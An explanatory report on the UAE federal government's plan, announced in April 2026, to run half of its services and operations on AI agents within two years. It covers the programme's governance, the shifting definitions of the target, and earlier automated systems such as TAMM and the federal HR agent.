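# The UAE's plan to run half of its federal government on AI agents by 2028

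## What was announced in April 2026 and who runs the programme

The Agentic AI Project is the United Arab Emirates (UAE) federal government's programme to move half of its work to AI agents within two years. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, working through other computer systems, instead of only answering questions. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced the project at a Cabinet meeting on Thursday 23 April 2026. He has since called the kind of administration the project should produce "UAE Government 4.0".

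The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the target as 50 per cent of government "sectors, services, and operations". A service is something a person or business asks government for, such as a permit renewal. An operation is internal work, such as purchasing or audit. It is not obvious what would count as half of these, and officials have since worded the target differently. The Cabinet expected lower running costs, higher productivity and quicker services, and planned to introduce agents in phases, assessing their performance before any wider rollout.

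Sheikh Mohammed said that AI would become the government's "executive partner", which would support decisions, run operations and evaluate the results. In a post on X, which The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) quoted the same day, he said more bluntly that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". This goes further than the usual claim for digital government, that software delivers what officials have decided. But it was a political statement, not yet a legal one. The other resolutions on digital government that the Cabinet passed that day deal with service standards, data and project planning, and none of them gives an agent the power to make decisions.

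The Cabinet set no calendar date for the end of the two years. The natural reading is April 2028, two years after the announcement, because Sheikh Mohammed described a fixed period during which he would also assess ministers on their progress. But officials have kept repeating "within two years", which, taken literally, moves the deadline later each time. Mohammad bin Abdullah Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, said "within the next two years" in June, in Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026), and the phrase was still in use in late November.

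Most of the public record consists of announcements like these, many of them from WAM, the state news agency. When an announcement reports a "launch", readers can safely conclude that an official presented something, but they need other evidence to know whether anybody uses it or whether it works.

### From a web form to an agent

When a small company renews an employee's work permit through a web form, its clerk finds the right page, types in the passport number and job title, uploads the documents, pays, and waits for an official to check the file. The software does little more than store what the clerk enters. A chatbot on the same site can tell the clerk which documents the renewal needs or why the last application was sent back, but the clerk still has to complete the renewal.

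An agent starts from the goal. The clerk asks for a renewal, and the AI model behind the agent picks a first step, such as fetching the employee's record from an identity database. If the record shows that the health insurance lapsed last month, the model might next query the insurer's system or message the company. The agent keeps choosing steps based on the latest result until it can deliver a renewed permit, or until it gets stuck and hands the file to an official.

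Older automation also chains steps together, but a programmer fixes their order in advance, and a case the programmer did not foresee stops the program. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it can handle more cases, but it can also go wrong in ways nobody anticipated. A chatbot that misreads a rule gives bad advice, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake may file the wrong application or cancel a valid permit.

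All of this depends on the agent being able to reach the records, so two Cabinet decisions of 23 April are important. The first makes digital records the official source of core data for government services. The second is a data-sharing policy under which government collects a piece of data once and then uses it across federal entities, the governments of the individual emirates and the private sector. Without such data sharing, an agent at one ministry would have to ask the company for a document that another ministry already holds, and the company would gain little over filling in a web form.

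The definitions in circulation are vague about how far an agent may go by itself. The National described agents as working "with limited supervision", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* uses the phrase "limited human intervention". It helps to separate three degrees of autonomy.

At the lowest degree of autonomy, the agent assists an official. It gathers a company's permit file, flags lapsed insurance and drafts a recommendation, and the official makes the decision and carries it out. At the next degree, the agent prepares the renewal, then issues the permit and collects the fee once an official approves. At the highest degree, the agent issues the permit without approval, before any official has looked at the case. Human review, meaning a check by an official who can change or stop the agent's decision,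 can then happen only afterwards, on a sample of cases or when somebody complains.

In practice, these degrees will overlap. An official who approves four hundred renewals a day is barely reviewing them. A ministry might also sensibly let an agent grant renewals alone but have it send every refusal to a person, so one service would run at two degrees at once.

In April the prime minister described the highest degree of autonomy, with models that run "an independent series of actions without human intervention". The first four federal agents, launched in May, sound far more modest. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, the procurement agent "supports procurement teams" and the customer service agent gives staff faster access to information. The government calls all of this "agentic AI", so it could count half of government as running on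 agents whether officials just have better tools or rarely handle cases themselves.

### Which government the target covers

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Each has its own hereditary ruler and government. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the highest body in the state, and elect the president from among themselves. With the Council's agreement, the president appoints the prime minister, who heads the Cabinet that runs the federal ministries. By custom the ruler of Abu Dhabi, currently Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is president, and the ruler of Dubai, currently Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, is prime minister.

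The UAE also has a Federal National Council, a partly elected assembly of forty members that debates draft laws but cannot block them. This partly explains how quickly the government acted in April. The president gave a directive, and it took only one Cabinet meeting to turn that into a national target with a deadline.

The 1971 constitution gives the federation foreign policy, defence, nationality, passports, residence and immigration, federal taxes, and a large part of labour law, education and health. The emirates control everything else, including land, municipal services, oil and gas, and most trade licensing. In practice the division is not strict. Abu Dhabi and Dubai have their own courts and health authorities, and in Dubai a local directorate handles residence permits under federal law.

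The 50 per cent target applies to federal entities, meaning the ministries and authorities of the national government. It therefore covers ordinary work permits and VAT audits, but not a Dubai restaurant's trade licence. Abu Dhabi and Dubai have their own AI programmes, which are easy to confuse with the federal one, especially because the federal prime minister also rules Dubai and Dubai's press office publishes the federal Cabinet's announcements.

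### Who does what

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan oversees the project. He is the president's brother, a vice president, a deputy prime minister and the chairman of the Presidential Court, the president's office. Under him, Al Gergawi manages the work day to day. In April the Cabinet appointed Al Gergawi to lead a "taskforce". On 10 June Sharjah24 (2026) called him chairman of the project's Executive Committee, and nine days later he was chairman of its National Committee. These look like successive names for one body. His ministry also organises the workshops where federal entities choose work for agents.

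Sheikh Mansour also chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The prime minister created it on 28 April by renaming the Ministerial Development Council, which Sheikh Mansour was already chairing in January, according to UAE Cabinet's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Development Council reviews updates* (2026). The council reviews policies, draft laws and strategies from federal entities and makes recommendations on them before they reach the Cabinet. It also supervises all plans and projects that extend AI across federal work, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. It considered ministries' readiness for AI in May, according to Aletihad's *Mansour bin Zayed chairs Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development meeting* (2026), and the project's second phase in September,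 according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). This arrangement gives the project a powerful sponsor, but it also means that the person who oversees the project chairs the council that reviews it.

Standards and data belong to a newer body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which the prime minister approved on 14 June. It reports directly to the Cabinet. Its chairman is Omar Sultan Al Olama, who in 2017 became the world's first minister for AI. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* lists the three bodies whose functions it combines:

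- the Office of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications, which was Al Olama's own office;
- the digital government sector of the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority;
- the UAE Data Office, which a law of 2021 set up to regulate the protection of personal data.

The merger makes practical sense because an agent that renews a permit needs data, a digital service and an AI model, and before June three different organisations had a say in those. Global Government Forum's *UAE creates dedicated artificial intelligence and data authority* (2026) also describes the change as bringing digital government under a single mandate. But the Authority now has conflicting jobs. It leads the national AI strategy and has to raise the digital economy's share of GDP, while also setting the standards for AI and data and making federal entities comply with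 them. Its power over the emirates is weaker, as its task there is "alignment and integration" between federal and local projects, without the power to give orders.

The federal entities are responsible for converting their services and operations. Under a framework the Cabinet adopted on 18 May, each entity forms a team led by its minister or head and made up of its senior managers for services, operations, digital transformation and AI. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, these teams carry out the change and also "set targets and establish assessment indicators" for it. Some of that is unavoidable, since a tax authority knows its own work better than a central committee does. But the prime minister is assessing the same ministers on how quickly they adopt AI, so the people with the most to gain from a good figure help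 decide how to measure it. All the bodies running the programme also answer to the government that set the target.

### Timeline, April to December 2026

The order of events is a little unusual. The target came in April and the first agents in May, but the body responsible for AI standards did not exist until June. Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap* that the Cabinet approved a full strategy only on 25 November. That left about seventeen months if the deadline is counted from April. Federal entities were therefore choosing work for agents months before they had a strategy or an approved shared platform. This need not be a mistake, because small early projects can teach a government what its strategy should contain.

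- 23 April: the Cabinet announces the 50 per cent target and the two-year limit.
- 28 April: the Ministerial Development Council takes its new name and its AI remit.
- 18 May: the Cabinet assigns roles to federal entities, approves a first list of services to convert and starts a training programme for 80,000 employees.
- 20 May: more than 400 ministers and officials attend a retreat in Abu Dhabi, where the government launches its first four agents.
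- 10 June: more than 300 people from 50 federal entities attend a workshop that opens a 90-day round of work on agents.
- 14 June: the prime minister approves the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority.
- 10 August: Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) reports the launch of the project's "strategic track" before more than 100 officials.
- 2 September: the Cabinet adopts an AI system to advise on decisions, the subject of Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*.
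- 9 September: Aletihad reports the Ministerial Council's review of the second phase, a day after 90 days from the June workshop run out.
- 14 October: Emarat Al Youm's *منصور بن زايد* (2026) reports that the Ministerial Council has reviewed progress on a national technical system for agents.
- 23 November: the government unveils Mira, an AI assistant for the public, which is to open from March 2027, according to Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*.
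- 25 November: the Cabinet approves the strategy and FedAI, the shared platform for agents, and reviews the launch plan for Mira.
- 27 November: Gulf News reports the first 17 technology partners for FedAI.
- 8 December: 27 federal entities are taking part in Mira Lab, where the public can help to design and test services, in The National's *UAE launches Mira Lab at Gitex Global* (2026).

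## What the 50 per cent target counts

Checking in 2028 whether half of the federal government runs on AI agents will require knowing what to count, how many of those things exist in total, and how much an agent must do for its work to qualify. The government has not publicly settled any of these. Officials have described the target in at least six ways, and a ministry could meet one version while falling far short of another.

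### How the wording changed

The first version of the target was the most demanding. In Dubai Media Office's English text, the prime minister spoke on 23 April of moving half of government to agentic AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Emirates247's *50% of government services to run on AI in 2 years* (2026), which follows the Arabic of his post on X almost word for word, uses the phrase "self-executing and driving models". Taken literally, this wording requires the highest degree of autonomy, so a work permit renewal that an official had to approve would not count.

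The April target also covered "sectors", which are very hard to count. Health might be a sector, but nobody can say when health has moved to agents, or whether one agent in a hospital is enough. Press reports also differed on the unit. Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) reported that half of sectors, services and operations "will run on Agentic AI", while Fast Company Middle East's *UAE targets 50% autonomous AI integration across government by 2028* reported that agents would be deployed across half of federal entities. If entities were the unit, the target would be nearly trivial to meet. At the June workshop, each of about 50 entities had to pick one service or operation for an agent, and counting every entity with one agent would bring the figure close to 100 per cent.

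*Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, which Dubai Media Office published earlier in May, still referred to autonomy. The framework that the Cabinet adopted on 18 May did not. According to Dubai Media Office, it calls for entities to turn "at least 50 per cent" of federal services and operations into "Agentic AI systems and operation models". Dropping the sectors made the target easier to check, because a ministry can list its services. The target also became easier to meet without the reference to autonomy, since a ministry could now argue that a service counts when an agent drafts a recommendation and an official does the rest.

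Two days later Al Gergawi included sectors again, but he also split the target in two. According to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026), one team has to convert 50 per cent of institutional operations, such as finance and internal audit, and another has to convert 50 per cent of services. Under a combined target, extra conversions in one category could make up for a shortfall in the other. For example, an entity with 100 services and 300 internal operations could reach 50 per cent by converting 200 operations and no services, and the public would see no change. Under separate targets, it would meet the one for operations but miss the one for services.

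Over the summer officials started to include smaller pieces of work. In June Al Gergawi spoke of operations, "procedures" and services. The Arabic announcement in August, Emarat Al Youm's *100 مسؤول في ورشة «مسار العمل الحكومي الاستراتيجي»* (2026), used the same three words, but the English version, ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), replaced procedures with "tasks". A permit renewal might consist of five procedures, including a health insurance check. If procedures count, a ministry gets credit for an agent that does only that check. The total then also depends on how finely each ministry divides its work.

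The strategy of 25 November has the loosest wording. It aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). An agent that summarises a file for an official supports the official's work, so even the lowest degree of autonomy would qualify.

There is little evidence that this was a planned retreat from April, and it looks more like careless drafting. Two days after the strategy, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the crown prince of Dubai and a deputy prime minister, was again writing about sectors, services and operations. He said they would move to operating models "based on" agentic AI (*قائمة على*), according to the Arabic daily Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026). The effect could still be the same as that of a planned retreat, because in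 2028 the government will be able to pick whichever version of the target it has met.

The Arabic sources do not settle the matter. The official term for agentic AI, *الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد*, literally means "assistant AI", which suggests software that helps an official. But on 3 September Al Bayan described the goal as assistant AI models that are *ذاتية التنفيذ والقيادة*, "self-executing and self-directing", which is close to the prime minister's phrase from April. In October Al Olama, the AI minister, instead used *وكلاء* ("agents") and said they would deliver half of federal services, according to Emarat Al Youm. Al Bayan's Arabic account of the November Cabinet meeting names the strategy but leaves out its numerical targets, so it cannot be used to check the phrase "supported by".

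### A worked example

A hypothetical federal entity has 100 services and handles 10 million transactions a year. As in most organisations, a few services are very busy and many are hardly used.

| Group of services | Share of services | Transactions a year | Share of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rarely used services | 50% | 400,000 | 4% |
| 45 services in the middle | 45% | 3,600,000 | 36% |
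| 5 busiest services | 5% | 6,000,000 | 60% |

If the entity converts the 50 rarely used services, it meets the 50 per cent target but leaves 96 out of every 100 transactions unchanged. If it converts the five busiest services instead, agents take part in most of what the public asks of it, but it reports only 5 per cent and appears to have failed. A minister assessed on the figure has an obvious reason to prefer the first option, particularly if the rarely used services are also the simple ones.

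Transactions are the better measure for most purposes, but a ministry that counted only transactions could ignore important services that few people use. A service that recognises unusual foreign medical degrees might get 300 requests a year, each of which decides whether somebody can work. Internal operations often have no natural transaction. A ministry may issue 20,000 purchase orders and write one annual audit plan, and staff hours would be a fairer measure of that work. The government would do best to publish the share of services and the share of transactions side by side. Entities should already have the transaction numbers, because the June workshop listed annual transactions among the criteria for choosing work, according to Al Bayan.

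The degree of autonomy changes the result at least as much. Suppose the entity converts its five busiest services as follows:

- in three services, with 3.5 million transactions, the agent assists an official, who decides and carries out the decision;
- in one service, with 1.5 million transactions, the agent acts after an official approves;
- in one service, with 1 million transactions, the agent acts without approval.

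Four different figures can accurately describe the entity on the same day, depending on what is counted. Under the November wording, it can report that agents support 60 per cent of its transactions. The share falls to 25 per cent if an agent has to carry out the transaction itself, with or without approval, and to 10 per cent under the April wording. If the last service sends every refusal to an official, and one application in five is refused, agents decide only 8 per cent of transactions alone.

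The lower figures are not necessarily worse. Sending refusals to a person is probably good practice, and a government trying to meet the April wording would have a reason to stop doing it. Readers need the split between the three degrees, which a single percentage does not show.

A ministry must also decide when a service counts as converted. An agent that handles one renewal in twenty as a trial is working on the service, but most applicants will never deal with it. The June workshop illustrates the problem. Entities were supposed to launch their chosen service or operation within 90 days, but the three stages Al Bayan listed were exploring the options, designing the new process and preparing an implementation plan. An entity could finish all three before an agent had handled any cases.

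The total number of services can also change. If an entity has converted 40 of its 100 services and then abolishes 20 of the other 60 because nobody uses them, its share rises from 40 to 50 per cent without any new agent. Abolishing useless services is worthwhile, and the government was doing it before this project began. Under an earlier campaign against red tape, it told ministries to remove at least 2,000 procedures, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid*. But the share means little unless the government keeps measuring it against a list of services fixed on a certain date.

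### When the two years end

In his April post, the prime minister said the government had "a specific date" for the transformation, in Emirates247's translation, but he gave a period of two years. Counted from the announcement, that period ends on 23 April 2028. The "next two years" that Al Gergawi promised on 19 June would end in June 2028, and Al Olama's "coming two years" (*العامين المقبلين*), in Emarat Al Youm on 14 October, would end in October 2028. The phrase "within two years" appeared again in the statement of 27 November. Read literally, that gives the government until late November 2028, seven months after the original deadline.

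Probably nobody intended to extend the deadline. Officials seem to be repeating a slogan, and none of them has said that the deadline moved, so April 2028 is still the best-supported date. The looser phrase "by 2028", which appears in some headlines, could mean the first day of that year or the last. A figure published in November 2028 would still be useful, but it would show what the government had achieved in 31 months rather than 24.

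### Half the time, and 90 per cent better

Besides its numerical targets for training staff and keeping agents on secure infrastructure, the November strategy aims to cut the time spent on operations and drafting strategies by at least 50 per cent, and to raise the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90 per cent. Neither target has a starting value or an end date in Gulf News' text, which comes from WAM.

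The target for time is reasonable, but it could refer to staff time or to waiting time. Both are worth knowing, though a company applying for an employee's work permit cares only about the wait. Suppose the company waits ten days, and an official spends 40 minutes of that time on the file. An agent cuts the official's work to ten minutes, but the wait falls only to nine days, because most of it was for the employee's medical test. The ministry has reduced staff time by 75 per cent and the company's waiting time by 10 per cent.

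The starting point matters even more, because the government had already told ministries, in the same campaign that removed procedures, to cut the time procedures take by at least 50 per cent within a year. Suppose a procedure took eight days before that order and four after it. The ministry met the new target before it had any agents if the starting point is eight days, but it still has to get down to two days if the starting point is four.

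In May, Al Gergawi told the Abu Dhabi retreat that the strategy and governance team would seek a tenfold increase in the speed of complex decisions, according to Aletihad. That would cut the time they take by 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the November strategy. The two targets do not cover quite the same work, so this does not prove that the government lowered its ambition. Halving the time is more believable, though, because complex decisions often wait on consultation and legal checks, which an agent cannot shorten much.

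A 90 per cent improvement in accuracy is possible only for a ministry that starts by deciding about 53 per cent of cases correctly or fewer, and the UAE government probably did not mean to say that about itself. A ministry that already decides 95 per cent of cases correctly would have to get about 180 per cent right. The May version, a "100 per cent improvement in decision accuracy and quality", would need a starting point of 50 per cent or lower.

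A more sensible reading is that the government wants 90 per cent fewer errors. The ministry's error rate would then have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, or from 500,000 wrong decisions to 50,000 in a service with 10 million cases. To prove such a drop, a ministry would need to know its error rate before it introduced the agents, so experienced officials would have to re-examine a random sample of old cases. "Quality" is even vaguer and could end up meaning a customer satisfaction score.

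### What the government has published

None of the main announcements between April and November defines a converted service, gives the total number of services and operations, or reports what share of them agents now handle. The government must have at least some of this information, because in June federal entities began to list their services and operations, along with the applications they already had or were developing. By 9 September the Ministerial Council was discussing the results of the first phase, which had surveyed, assessed and prioritised services, operations and tasks. Al Bayan's report of that meeting gives no numbers from the survey.

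The closest thing to a progress figure came on 20 May, when Al Gergawi said his ministry was running around 140 agentic AI assistants on a platform called GovAI. On the same day the government launched what it called its first four agents. Both statements can be true if the 140 were small tools for individual staff and the four were meant for the whole federal government, but then officials are using one name for very different things. A count of agents is a poor measure of progress in any case, because one agent could handle a million renewals while a hundred others sit unused.

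Two existing systems might eventually supply better numbers. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid launches Proactive Government Performance System* describes a platform for tracking the performance of federal entities, which may hold usable starting values. But the government projected that the platform itself would improve performance by an average of 60 per cent, so it will be hard to tell which gains came from agents. The "control tower" that Al Olama described in October is more promising. It records the actions and decisions of agents in federal services so that staff and other AI systems can audit them. If it works as he said, the government could use its records to count how many cases agents handled and how many of those an official approved first.

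### The 75 per cent goals

Two bodies at the centre of the project have set themselves a higher target. At a June workshop for 600 of their staff, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs presented plans to convert 75 per cent of its "operations and specialised functions", and the Presidential Court announced that it would convert 75 per cent of its services within two years, according to Sharjah24. Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* merged these into one pledge covering operations, services and specialised functions at both bodies, but in the original announcement the ministry's goal does not mention services and the Court's does not mention operations.

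These goals will not raise the national figure much. If the government averaged the percentages of 50 entities, two of them at 75 per cent instead of 50 would raise the average by one point. If it counted transactions, the effect would probably be smaller, since neither body handles permits or licences in bulk. The goals matter more as an example to other ministries, because Sheikh Mansour chairs the Court and Al Gergawi runs the ministry. The ministry has said it will move from assessment and training to pilots and then to full rollout, so it will have to decide for itself when a pilot becomes a converted operation. It could publish that rule, with a list of its operations and the degree of autonomy in each, long before 2028.

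## The automated services already running before April 2026

The UAE had automated much of its government work before the prime minister set the 50 per cent target, so anyone checking the result in 2028 will need to know the starting point. Otherwise, a ministry could raise its share of agentic services by renaming an old renewal system, with no change for applicants. Supporters also cite older systems as evidence that the project can succeed. Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* presented the April framework as the latest in a series of AI systems for measuring performance, planning strategy and making laws. The National's editorial *The UAE is on a journey* (2026) pointed to Abu Dhabi's TAMM app as a track record. But some of these systems were still plans in April 2026, and most of the others do not work like agents.

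### Online services and fixed rules

The federal government first moved its services to websites and then to mobile phones. UAE Pass, the national digital identity, gave people a single way to sign in. In September, Al Amir (2026) reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that federal entities had completed more than 308 million digital transactions over the past year through 1,633 digital services. The service count is the closest thing to a public total for checking the target, and half of it would be 817 services. It leaves out internal operations and any service that people still cannot use online.

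Much of this work needs no AI. A programmer can write fixed rules for renewing a permit: thirty days before it expires, check for unpaid fines, check the insurance, charge the card and issue the new permit. No official handles the case, so the software has the highest degree of autonomy, but it never works out what to do next. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) describes robotic process automation, in which software repeats a task across several programs, as relying entirely on predefined instructions.

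A strict definition of an agent needs two conditions to exclude both chatbots and software that follows fixed rules. The software must do something in another system, such as issue a document or take a payment, and it must choose its steps based on what it finds along the way. The World Economic Forum adds continuous learning as a condition, but this is too demanding, since an agent can plan a renewal with a model that never changes.

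A loose definition covers any service in which an AI model helps, even if it only answers questions or makes recommendations. The government's own description falls somewhere between this and a strict definition. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* describes an assistant that finds the right service, collects information and completes "permitted actions", but it doesn't specify whether the assistant or a programmer decides the order of those actions.

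Fixed rules are often a better choice than agents because, where the law sets a clear test, they give the same answer every time and are cheap to run and easy to audit. The World Economic Forum also accepts that older automation is sometimes more appropriate. A target that counts only agents gives ministries a reason to replace rules that work or relabel them as agents.

### TAMM and AutoGov

TAMM is the Abu Dhabi government's app, so its services do not count towards the federal target. When the emirate's Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a new version on 14 October 2025, the app offered more than 1,100 services from over 90 public and private partners. The new version included AutoGov, which handles recurring tasks such as licence renewals, utility payments and routine medical appointments.

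A due date seems to trigger AutoGov. According to The Next Web's *Abu Dhabi already runs its government on AI*, TAMM detects when a user's national ID, health insurance or vehicle registration is about to expire, and AutoGov then does the paperwork and pays the fee before the user asks. Users approve renewals in advance by choosing settings, and neither account mentions an official who checks each one. The arrangement resembles a standing order at a bank. The department did not explain at the launch how AutoGov handles cases where an agent would behave differently from a script, such as when an insurer has cancelled the user's policy.

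TAMM also has an AI Assistant, which the department says can complete many services on a user's behalf. Other functions use AI for a single step. If a user photographs a broken streetlight, the app sends the picture to the right department, which cannot close the case until the user confirms the repair. Recognising the streetlight probably requires AI, but fixed rules could handle the remaining steps.

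Mohamed Al Askar, TAMM's director general, told Aletihad that TAMM eliminates 34 million visits to service centres and saves 5.5 million government working hours each year. These figures are for the whole app, and Al Askar gave none for AutoGov, which was new at the time. The emirate has about 4.1 million residents, so 34 million visits would be about eight per resident each year. That makes sense only if most online transactions are counted as visits that somebody would otherwise have made. In its review of 2025, the Department of Government Enablement credited its customer experience strategy with 400,000 fewer visits, about 1 per cent of Al Askar's figure. The smaller number is a better guide to what a new agent might add, because online forms had already replaced most visits.

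### The federal human resources agent

The Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR) runs the federal system that looks most like an agent, which built on older software. FAHR (2020) describes Hamad, a virtual assistant that answered some inquiries around the clock. *27 Smart Digital Experiences for Federal Government Employees* (FAHR, 2023) covers the digital services in Bayanati, the federal government's personnel system.

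FAHR launched the HR AI Agent on 11 September 2025. Employees type or speak a request in Arabic or English, and the agent reads their data in Bayanati, then answers the question or completes the transaction. FAHR said in *UAE Government Launches HR AI Agent* (2025) that the agent would offer 108 services to more than 50,000 employees and was expected to save around 170,000 working hours a year in technical support and legal services. At 1,800 hours a year per job, that is the work of about 95 people. This is believable for a government of that size, but it was a forecast made on launch day.

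By 3 April 2026 the agent offered more than 136 services and automatically handled over 80 per cent of employees' inquiries, each within seven seconds, according to FAHR's *HR AI Agent* (2026). In the same month, the World Economic Forum reported "early results" in which the agent resolved over 80 per cent of inquiries about HR law and policy by itself. But FAHR had already announced 80 per cent at the launch, before the agent could have had much general use. The later figure may be a real measurement that happened to match, or the launch figure repeated.

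An answer given within seven seconds can be wrong. If an employee asks how much unpaid leave the law allows and believes a wrong number, the inquiry still counts as "resolved". FAHR's announcements include no error rate. The authority could estimate one with fairly little work by having its lawyers check a few hundred randomly chosen answers.

The World Economic Forum is not an independent judge here, because its publication lists FAHR among the contributors of case studies and an assistant minister from the UAE's Ministry of Cabinet Affairs signed one of the forewords. Al Gergawi, who runs that ministry, then called the publication a new international endorsement of the government's progress, according to Al Jundi's *World Economic Forum Highlights UAE Model for Agentic AI in Government Transformation*.

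According to the case study, FAHR began with frequent requests for information, such as explaining a policy or telling employees which services they were eligible for, because mistakes there carried limited risk. A good chatbot can do the same work, so the transactions are better evidence of an agent. FAHR said at the launch that the agent automated 80 per cent of employees' self-service HR transactions, which employees could already complete without help from HR staff. It did not say whether a manager still has to approve requests that the agent submits, such as a request for leave. FAHR's undated page *HR AI Agent* calls the software a "pilot version".

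### The performance system

The Proactive Government Performance System, which the prime minister launched in July 2025, is the fourth generation of Adaa, a system that dates from 2008. It continuously receives data from federal entities and, without being prompted, calculates performance indicators, predicts future results and writes summaries for leaders, who decide how to respond.

At the launch, Dubai Media Office said that the system could process over 150 million data points a month, provide leaders with over 50,000 "proactive insights" a year and save over 250,000 hours a year. The office also expected the system to eventually support over 250,000 users, so it would save about one hour per user per year. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed launches AI system to measure government performance* (2025) correctly reported the 250,000 hours as an aim.

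In April 2026 Middle East AI News wrote that the system was tracking over 150 million data points a month and generating more than 50,000 insights a year. At the launch, the same figures described the system's capacity. Even if they now describe real activity, 50,000 insights a year is about 200 every working day, and the total doesn't show whether a minister acted on any of them.

### The system for drafting laws

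In April 2025 the Cabinet approved what it calls a regulatory intelligence ecosystem and set up an office to run it. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system would link federal and local laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services. It would track new laws in other countries, look for gaps and contradictions in the UAE's own, and suggest changes. The Cabinet said the system would speed up law-making, from research to enactment, by "up to 70 percent".

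The best-known figure for AI in the UAE government, a 70 per cent acceleration of legislation, is still only a target. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* reported in 2025 that the system had already sped up legislation by that much. That cannot be right, because in January 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the Cabinet, said that the government was still developing the system, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). In November she still described it as in development, and the government hoped to open it to federal and local entities, legislators and lawyers in 2027, according to Al Bayan. The system is therefore still a plan, and nobody can yet say how much time it saves.

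Specialists will review the system's drafts, and human legislators will approve and issue the laws, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). In January 2026 the Cabinet's secretariat published a white paper, which it wrote with the consultancy PwC and Presight, a company in the Abu Dhabi AI group G42. The white paper also keeps humans as the decision-makers "at every critical point from data to decision", according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). It ranks coherent and clear legislation above faster law, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. That ranking fits awkwardly with the emphasis on 70 per cent.

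The original design went well beyond drafting laws. In May 2025 the secretariat spoke of "monitoring and immediately enforcing" them through direct connections to government databases. Such a system might detect that a company has broken a new rule and block its permits the same day, which would affect people far more than a quicker first draft. In November 2026 Al Hammadi spoke only of following up enforcement and assessing the effects of laws.

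### The AI adviser to the Cabinet

On 20 June 2025 the prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026. The system would analyse decisions immediately and give technical advice, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025).

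There is little evidence that this happened on time. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system in the present tense as an advisory member of all these boards, but gives no example of its advice. *The UAE is leading the charge* (Scott, 2026), an admiring article about AI in the UAE government, reported in February 2026 "aspirations for AI advisers" at a summit in Dubai. On 2 September, eight months after an AI adviser was due to start, the Cabinet approved the "launch and use" of a Cabinet AI Adviser System. This may be a replacement for an earlier system, or it may be the first version that ministers could use.

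Al Amir reported that 32 specialised AI assistants would analyse policies, legislation and strategies, assess their likely effects, review practice in other countries and make recommendations. They would also track how entities carried out the Cabinet's decisions, which ministers would still make. The Cabinet published no time savings, which is reasonable because it had only just approved the system.

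### Labour services

The labour ministry, the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MOHRE), handled over 16 million "AI-powered" transactions in the first half of 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *UAE’s MOHRE completes 16 million AI-powered digital transactions* (2026). At that rate, it would account for about a tenth of all federal digital transactions. "AI-powered" could mean that AI decided the case, read a passport scan or answered a question on the website, which would be very different roles in issuing work permits. The figure also includes transactions from about ten weeks after the April announcement.

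Even before the Agentic AI Project, MOHRE had a reason to record as many transactions as possible as using AI. The UAE's national AI strategy calls for every service and all data analysis to use AI by 2031, according to MOHRE's *Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Labour Market Operations and Services in the UAE* (2025). The ministry could easily carry those records over into a count of agentic services.

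### Which systems count as agents

| System | In use by April 2026? | What it does without a person | Strict definition | Loose definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGov | Launched in Abu Dhabi | Renews, pays and books according to a user's settings | Probably not | Yes |
| TAMM AI Assistant | Yes, in Abu Dhabi | Completes some services on a user's behalf | Possibly | Yes |
| HR AI Agent | Yes | Answers questions and completes self-service transactions | Possibly | Yes |
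| Performance system | Launched | Analyses data, predicts results and writes summaries | No | Yes |
| Law-drafting system | No | Would find gaps and propose drafts | No | Once in use |
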